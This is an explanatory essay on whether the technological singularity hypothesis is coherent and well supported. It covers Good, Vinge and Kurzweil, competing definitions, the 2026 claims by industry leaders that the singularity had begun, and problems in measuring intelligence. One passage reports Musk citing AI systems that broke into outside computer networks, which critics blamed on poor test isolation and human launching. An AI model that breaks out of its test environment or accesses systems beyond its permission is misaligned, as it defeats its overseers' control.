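# The technological singularity: whether the claim is coherent and how well it is supported

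## What does the singularity claim say, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history, after which past experience would be a poor guide to the future. In most versions, the cause is machine intelligence. People build machines that are good at designing machines, those machines design better ones, and change soon becomes too fast for people to follow. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes such a break. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and its best-known proponents have predicted dates from 1978 to 2045.

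Most versions of the singularity claim centre on recursive self-improvement, a feedback process in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to AI research and the improved AI then contributes more. For example, a program might write part of the code for training its successor. If the successor writes better code, the model after that may arrive sooner or be stronger. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by this process. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, since each round might bring a smaller gain than the one before.

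A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses a stricter definition, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The definition does not require consciousness. As Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note, a machine need not be conscious to act effectively on its preferences, and chess programs already do so in a small way.

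Transhumanism, which is often associated with the singularity hypothesis, is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. It is partly a forecast and partly a value judgement. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion but reject transhumanist goals, or hope for much longer lives without expecting one.

### From a conversation to a mechanism

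The first known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long obituary, with no date, no mechanism and no mention of thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, which is not a forecast of runaway progress. Later authors have nonetheless treated the remark as a founding text.

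The argument about machines developed separately. In 1951 the computer pioneer Alan Turing argued that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, then described how this could happen.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one to match a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one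 far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he looked to specially bred human geniuses to produce the explosion, but he thought the odds were against a ceiling.

Three years later, Good (1965) condensed the argument into a few lines that later writers often quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile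 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good argued the last step only briefly. He had shown, at most, that the machine could design a better machine. He did not say how much better it would be or how long the work would take, and an explosion depends on both. He did give a reason to expect little delay between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no calculation to support this.

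Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, made of simple connected units modelled loosely on brain cells, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, though his guess about neural networks looks good in hindsight. He was also less sure than some of his successors that the outcome would be welcome. He put the machine's value at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

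### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, took the word "singularity", which von Neumann had used in passing, and made it the name of an event. According to his own list of his nonfiction, he first published on the subject in an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, made the term popular. In it, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

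Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks might do so together with their users; links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his timing largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, that period has not ended.

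Vinge draws these consequences from an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans can run the trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be to humans what humans are to other animals. They would soon produce still more intelligent minds, on a shorter time scale, and human models of the future would then be useless. Here Vinge differed from von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so even a great wealth of new technology would not qualify without it.

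Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity did not arrive, which few writers on the subject had done. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. But some suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than usually estimated, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge reasoned that if they were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement.

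The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its widest readership and its most detailed timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This is broader than Good's explosion or Vinge's superhuman minds, since the definition does not mention intelligence. He attributes the change to a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology, like biological evolution before it, speeds up as each stage supplies the tools for the next. He estimates that the power of information technology doubles about every year and the rate of basic technical innovation doubles every decade. At those rates, the twenty-first century would contain some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

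Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to come from modelling the human brain. In questions and answers about the book, he estimates that ten quadrillion calculations per second would match all the brain's regions, and he expects that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. Brain scanning would supply the software, with effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Machines would then redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, until unenhanced humans could not follow. He dates the singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

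AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the break should come at a billionfold, or why the machines he expects in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. The threshold might be an upper bound, but it does not pick out a particular year.

Kurzweil also tied the hypothesis to transhumanism far more closely than Good had. He expects humans to merge with their machines, using robots the size of blood cells to repair the body and extend the brain, and to live as long as they wish. He thinks our successors would still be human. Vinge had considered a similar hope and found it unsettling, because a mind that grew forever would eventually have little in common with the person it began as.

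### Who took the idea up

The first organised enthusiasts were the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle of transhumanists that formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. They discussed the singularity alongside life extension, freezing the dead for later revival, and copying minds into computers. Kurzweil later thanked More in his book as one of its expert readers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had taken part in Extropian discussions, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute later said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and described its aim as working out how to make the consequences good. It worried that a powerful machine might use up resources people need to survive, out of indifference rather than malice. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky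 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a long exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world. "Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off.

Academics mostly avoided the subject. Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and the institute's own workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put scholars off. The idea gained wider acceptance through parts of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of helping others. Many people there came to regard superintelligent AI as one of the greatest risks of the century. The AI companies drew staff and vocabulary from the same circles, and in 2026 several of their leaders declared that the singularity had begun.

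### Three kinds of growth

Accelerating growth can mean very different things. In linear growth, which does not accelerate, a quantity gains the same amount in every period. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it takes almost 50,000 years to become a thousand times larger.

A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time is constant. At 2% a year, a good rate for a rich country's economy, it doubles about every 35 years. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), or roughly 350 years at that rate. It takes about 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years, and about 10 if it doubles every year, as Kurzweil believes information technology does. However fast it grows, an exponential quantity never becomes infinite, and no date on its curve marks a change in the pattern of growth.

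On a hyperbola the doublings themselves get shorter. Chalmers illustrates this with an argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers in question. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, however many of them there are. If speed starts at 1 and *t* is the time in years, then at each doubling

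speed = 4 / (4 − *t*),

which grows past every limit as *t* approaches 4. The thousandfold rise is complete about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and the millionfold rise about two minutes before it.

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Kurzweil illustrates the word with a simpler version of the same curve, 1/*x*, which becomes arbitrarily large as *x* shrinks towards zero. Chalmers acknowledges that no physical machine could follow the curve all the way, and claims only that the process might push speed and intelligence up to whatever limits physics sets. Kurzweil doesn't forecast such a curve either. He insists that growth rates will stay finite, though growth will look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects the growth rate itself to rise exponentially, which is faster than plain exponential growth but still gives a finite value on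 every date.

### Two questions

In late 2026 AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so the first round of Good's loop is under way. Governments and companies may have very little time to prepare for far more capable systems if each round speeds up the next, but they may have decades if research problems get harder as fast as AI gets better at solving them.

Whether the singularity hypothesis is coherent is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it, and answering one settles little about the other. Coherence depends on whether Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predict the same thing, and whether "intelligence" is exact enough for anyone to tell that it has exploded. The four-year hyperbola is coherent, but that alone is no reason to believe a real laboratory will follow it. A century of falling computer prices is solid evidence, but it could be evidence only of cheap computing.

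## Do the different definitions share a common core?

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil predicted different events, and later writers added further meanings. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature and notes that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several.

Six meanings matter most for judging the hypothesis:

| Meaning | What has to happen | Who has used it |
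|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology keeps improving at an exponential or faster rate | Kurzweil |
| Limit to prediction | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems build still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | Good |
| Arrival of superintelligence | Someone creates an intelligence greater than any human's | Singularity Institute |
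| Merger | People join their brains to AI and become much smarter | Kurzweil, in a magazine interview |
| Mathematical infinity | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Almost nobody |

In one of the rarer uses on Sandberg's list, technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point at which change stops speeding up and begins to slow down. This nearly reverses the usual picture. The Extropians' FAQ once defined the singularity this way. Yudkowsky (2007) objected that this is only a definition, with no argument for why that point would matter.

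### Where the meanings come apart

Any of these events could happen without some of the others. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people range from 90 to 110 on some scale, and that machines start at 0 and gain 5 points a year. For eighteen years every machine is less capable than every person. The machines then cross the whole human range in four years, which observers might remember as a sudden leap even though the rate of improvement never changed.

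Acceleration is also possible without superintelligence. Computers could become exponentially cheaper for a century without designing a better computer. An intelligence explosion could also begin and then stop at a ceiling not far above human ability. Chalmers combines two of the meanings by defining a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. His definition is clearer than most, but it excludes a superintelligence that human engineers built slowly.

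Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's limit to prediction) and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are that technological change speeds up further change, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves. The core claims support one another, and a person could easily believe all three.

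The three strong claims are hard to reconcile. The first is that technology follows curves smooth enough for people to predict roughly when particular inventions will arrive. The second is that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. The third is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that the process runs away until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the second and third claims.

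Kurzweil reaches 2045 by extending trends well past the date when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test. If Vinge is right, such forecasts should become unreliable once machines are smarter than people. On Good's account, progress should also speed up sharply at about that time, because machines would take over the research that improves them. Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves before 2045, which makes it harder to see why earlier trends should still give the date.

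Vinge, too, predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive. This is consistent with his view, because someone can predict when a limit will be reached without seeing past it. His prediction that the human era would end shortly afterwards is harder to defend, because it is a claim about what lies beyond the limit.

The strong claim about prediction goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level, but someone who cannot name its next move can still predict that it will win. Vinge's limit is therefore better read as a warning that details will be hard to predict, which makes it a likely effect of superintelligence rather than a rival definition of the singularity.

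### Infinity, mergers and economic growth

Almost nobody defends the mathematical infinity, although the word "singularity" most readily suggests it. Sandberg found one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a collapsing universe reaches an infinite information state. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working on the subject believes in a real infinity. He cites a 2003 exchange between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which Kurzweil said he expected growth to stay finite because it is hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

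The AI researcher Toby Walsh, a sceptic, also notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. According to Sandberg, the word has nonetheless led people to assume that the hypothesis involves a true infinity and to ignore it as unphysical. A proof that nothing can become infinite would refute hardly any of the proponents' claims.

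People disagree about how intelligent a machine would have to be to count as a singularity. Using infinity as the standard avoids this dispute, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone might choose. For this reason, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "strong" singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, and a "weak" one as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence. However, no physical machine could meet the strong definition.

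The merger of humans and machines is a different scenario that depends on different evidence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguishes a singularity of artificial intelligence, in which machines overtake people and may endanger them, from a singularity of enhanced humans, who use technology to overcome disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing the two. Better chatbots, for example, are little evidence that surgeons will be able to connect healthy brains to computers. The two scenarios overlap in Yudkowsky's account, in which people with brain-computer interfaces could start an intelligence explosion by designing better interfaces. That would take a long series of improvements, because a single successful implant would make people smarter only once.

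Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares some sixty years of definitions and finds that most authors coined terms that nobody reused. Economists have used "singularity" for events of very different sizes. In 2021, William Nordhaus defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in just under four years. In 2008, Robin Hanson described a singularity after which the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. Even if it doubled only once a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

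Neither of these definitions mentions intelligence. A world with superintelligent machines might not meet either one if production depended on steps the machines could not speed up.

### A shared form

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) proposes a schema for what the accounts have in common, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) adopts. Under this schema, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

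The schema is a good test for vague forecasts because it shows which part an author has left out. But different authors fill it in with different claims. Eden lists Good's quantity as intelligence, Kurzweil's as the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and Hanson's as economic growth. The physicist Eric Chaisson uses the rate at which energy flows through each unit of mass in a system, which he traces from galaxies to aeroplanes. Evidence about one of these quantities may have no bearing on another. For example, decades of cheaper computing support the first two parts of Kurzweil's hypothesis, but Good's could still be false.

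The second part is ambiguous even after an author has chosen a quantity. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units gained, from relative growth, the percentage gained. If a quantity rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its absolute growth increases while its relative growth stays at 100%. Exponential growth therefore satisfies the schema only on the absolute reading, and two people who agree on every future data point could still disagree about whether growth had accelerated.

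The third part, a discontinuity in human history, is the vaguest. It does not require the quantity itself to jump, since people might lose control of events when a smooth curve passes some level. But the schema sets no minimum size for the break, so by a loose standard the spread of farming or factories would qualify.

Chaisson's position shows that the third part, discontinuity, is a separate claim. According to Eden, he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the new minds would be no more important than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Even if he is right, this does not refute the hypothesis, because an event could be minor in the history of the galaxy and still end human control over human affairs.

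In his 2016 report, Eden added superintelligence to the list. The earlier definition had left it out because he and his co-authors took it to be implied. He argued that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This addition brings the schema much closer to a common claim, but it excludes Nordhaus, whose test is only a growth rate.

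Thorstad specifies every part of the definition before he argues against the hypothesis. In his version, artificial agents improve themselves, and their general intelligence grows exponentially or hyperbolically for a sustained period, until agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. This definition is specific enough to be false, but it is so demanding that a forecast could fall far short of it and still describe an upheaval.

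The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, responded to such criticism by dividing the hypothesis into weak and strong versions. Both concern a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. The weak version requires much less than the strong one, which includes the demanding assumptions about growth that critics attack. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. (These versions are unrelated to the "weak" and "strong" singularities of the 2020 paper.) *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities enough to affect safety in a short time.

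The weak version is easier to defend partly because less has to happen for it to be true. Suppose automation doubled the speed of AI research and progress then continued steadily at the new pace. The next few years might be dangerous, and the weak version could count as true. But the acceleration would have stopped after one step, and there might be no break in history.

### Did the singularity arrive in 2026?

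In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity. A few weeks earlier Elon Musk had posted that it had arrived, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, and in May Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said humanity was in its "foothills". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited as evidence AI systems that had broken into outside computer networks and solved open mathematical problems.

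The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that as far as he knew none of them had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and concluded that the world in 2026 met none of them. Testing it against the six meanings above gives a more mixed result.

If the singularity means accelerating change, Altman was right, but anyone could have said the same in 1965, when technology was already accelerating by Kurzweil's account. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Feeling that we are at a turning point is therefore not evidence that we are at one.

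On the second meaning, the limit to prediction, Marcus thinks people can still see ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone could tell whether the limit had been passed. In remarks quoted by The Week, he compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a falling traveller would cross without noticing. If he is right, neither Altman nor Marcus could have known whether Altman's statement was true. But a real limit to prediction ought to have detectable effects, such as expert forecasts becoming steadily less accurate, and none of the three offered evidence of that kind.

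Under two of the meanings, the singularity clearly hasn't happened. Nothing has become infinite, and Altman didn't suggest that it had. In an interview that Marcus cites, Kurzweil described the singularity as people merging with AI through brain interfaces, which hasn't happened either.

Superintelligence had not arrived either. For a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten tasks that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases. In his reply to Altman, he counted at most two that AI had achieved. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a count from mid-2026 goes out of date quickly, but a superintelligence should manage nearly all of them.

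According to The Week, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust a single score for intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the definition of superintelligence, because we can check task by task whether a machine meets it. A machine with such uneven abilities would not qualify yet.

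The intelligence explosion is the hardest meaning to judge. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but notes that current systems do not keep learning as they work, and compares them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system can design its own successor without human help. In June 2026 Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that AI had not reached that point. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of the AI laboratories begins to compound. Altman's case is strongest under this version, because AI already does a growing share of the laboratories' research.

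But an explosion requires more than some feedback. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that in computing they have done so since the first compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine instructions. Those loops ran for a long time without causing an explosion. To show that this one is different, Altman would need evidence that each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

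Musk's examples cannot supply that evidence. They show how capable AI systems had become by one date, whereas a claim of an explosion is about how the rate of progress changes. His critics also thought the break-ins were less remarkable than they seemed. Crowcroft blamed poor isolation of the test systems, and Marcus pointed out that a human at OpenAI had launched the one that reached the AI company Hugging Face. Even if both are wrong, an astonishing feat in July does not show that the next advance will come sooner.

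Marcus called Hassabis's phrase safer than Altman's, and it is, partly because it is so hard to check. The word "foothills" implies that a singularity lies ahead, but the remark doesn't specify how far off it is or how large a change it would be.

### A claim clear enough to argue about

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview about forecasts of human-level AI, lists fourteen common errors, one of which is to forecast very different things in the same words. The remedy is to choose one claim and state it in full. The intelligence explosion is the best candidate, because it names a cause and could turn out to be false. Accelerating change could be true without anything unusual happening, and the arrival of superintelligence leaves open how it came about. A clear version of the singularity hypothesis is this:

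> As AI takes over AI research, each round of improvement will speed up the next, and progress that would have taken years will take a single year. This will continue until AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which will cause a break in human history.

This version uses the stricter meaning of acceleration, in which the percentage rate of progress rises. The claim could be false even if AI did nearly all AI research, because progress might become three times faster and stay at that speed, or speed up for a while and level off well short of superintelligence. Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement, so evidence of recursive self-improvement alone cannot establish the claim. Either outcome could still satisfy the weak version if the burst of progress were fast enough.

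The last step, from superintelligence to a break in history, needs a separate argument. Chaisson's position shows that someone can accept all the earlier steps without accepting this one.

The claim also doesn't specify what AI would have to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three cases: AI improves only software, AI also improves chip technology, or AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Software improvements are likely to come first and have the shortest delays, since training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. If software improvements alone were too weak to sustain acceleration, better chips might still do so, but more slowly.

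## Can intelligence be measured well enough to say that it explodes?

An intelligence explosion is a kind of growth, so anyone who predicts one needs a quantity that grows. Using intelligence as that quantity raises three problems. First, there may be no single thing called general intelligence. Second, even if there is, we may be unable to rank very different systems by it. Third, a ranking would not support a claim such as "ten times more intelligent", which requires a scale with meaningful ratios.

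Temperature shows why the last problem is separate. People could rank days from cold to hot before anyone had a thermometer. Thermometers let them put numbers on the days, but a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same days are 68 and 50 degrees.

### One ability or many?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept *g* as a real ability, while others consider it a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in people, machines may not show the same correlations. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends *g* as a measure of how people differ, but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI" in comments on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

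Thorstad cites several authors who doubt that the concept of general intelligence is sound, including Prinz in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*. Thorstad accepts the concept for the sake of argument, so most of his case against the singularity hypothesis does not depend on these doubts.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is difficult to rank. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and they see no principled way to weight all those goals and environments. They also point out that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests without the broad competence that such a score suggests in a person.

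The weights given to different tasks can decide which system scores higher overall. Suppose that system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 on physical tasks, while system B scores 60 and 50. If both count equally, A leads by 60 to 55. If physical tasks count double, B leads by about 53 to 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless we can put intelligences in a single order.

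If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher under any choice of weights. The objection therefore matters less for superintelligence than for the period before it, when machines are ahead at some tasks and behind at others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry, that any measure people devise will be too human-centred to be accurate. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers said that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

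The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees with most of his colleagues about what tests should measure. As Ord explains, Chollet thinks intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than skill itself. By this definition, a system that reaches a given score after reading a thousand pages is more intelligent than one that reaches the same score after reading a million. A company that raised its scores by buying more data and computing power would have built a more capable system, but not necessarily a more intelligent one. Capabilities could therefore explode while intelligence stayed the same, and the effect on the world might be just as large.

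### Arguing without general intelligence

Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by replacing intelligence with two narrower abilities, G and H. G is any ability that makes a system better at building other systems with that ability, at least in proportion to how much of it the system has. H is an ability that people care about and that rises if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. Systems that program well would build systems that program better, and their reasoning would improve as well.

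Chalmers's argument does not need a single general intelligence. An explosion could be narrow, because each ability has to be linked to G separately. He finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

After hearing an early version of the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had not specified G, the abilities behind it, or the mathematical link between them. He added that nobody could tell human-level from superhuman AI without measuring the difference. Chalmers's published version suggests candidates for G, but it still needs numbers, because it defines "proportionately better" by ratios.

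Suppose each system can build a successor with 10% more G. If we record the logarithm of G instead, each generation adds the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so Chalmers's condition fails even though the machines are the same. He concedes that almost any measure that supports his argument can be rescaled so that the argument fails, and therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence. Intuition may be enough to rank a human above a mouse, but few people have any intuition about whether one program is 10% or 20% better at programming than another.

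### Faster is not the same as smarter

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which only computing power rises rapidly. The four-year hyperbola that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky is a speed explosion, because it doesn't require the AIs doing the research to become more intelligent. Walsh makes the same distinction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where he adapts an image from Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

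Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing. At a thousand times normal speed, they experience a full year in less than nine hours of our time. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, where everything would seem to slow almost to a halt.

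The extra power could go into adding inhabitants instead, which would not make any individual more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

People outside would see the simulated society speed up. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. The inhabitants would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. The society would eventually look to outsiders like an odd physical process. Hutter therefore asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the inhabitants nor the outsiders can observe one.

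However, the intelligence could affect outsiders even if they could not observe it. If the inhabitants sent out their discoveries, and their research did not have to wait for real-world experiments, we would receive a thousand years of ordinary research every year. That could cause a break in history even if no inhabitant was more intelligent than a good human scientist. Chalmers similarly argues that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

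Speed can also improve decisions. If a program speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to think between events, though it learns no more about them. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing power, so there is no sharp line between speed and intelligence. How much the answers improve has to be measured.

### Does capability keep up with computing power?

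Thorstad argues that capability grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who believes it to explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why the ability to design intelligent systems would grow in proportion to it.

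His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who compared computing power with performance in five fields. In each field they estimated how much performance improved when computing power rose tenfold:

| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold rise in computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 31 |
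| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 104 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Average temperature error | −0.33°F | 22 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 33 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 5 |

The oil figure already allows for drilling getting harder as companies use up the easy sites. The protein figure is weak because only five systems had usable data on computing power. But the pattern is similar across the fields, with each equal step in performance requiring another multiplication of computing power. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear growth in performance, so exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

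Ord's account of measurement weakens this conclusion, though he does not discuss Thorstad. The Elo ratings used to compare chess players are logarithmic. Leaving draws aside, every 400 points a player gains on an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, one 800 ahead has 100 to 1, and one 1,200 ahead has 1,000 to 1.

According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. This growth is linear on the Elo scale, but the same progress raised the odds of beating a player of fixed strength by about 24% a year, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 3.2 years. Both descriptions are correct, so the progress looks linear partly because it is measured in Elo.

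Part of Thorstad's objection still holds when strength is measured in odds instead of Elo points. Chess programs gained 242 points from each tenfold increase in computing power, which multiplies the odds by about four, so a thousandfold increase improves them only about 65-fold. Strength therefore grew more slowly than computing power on both scales. But on the odds scale, exponential growth in computing power is enough for exponential growth in strength, at a lower rate, so Thorstad's claim that computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially is true for Elo but not for odds.

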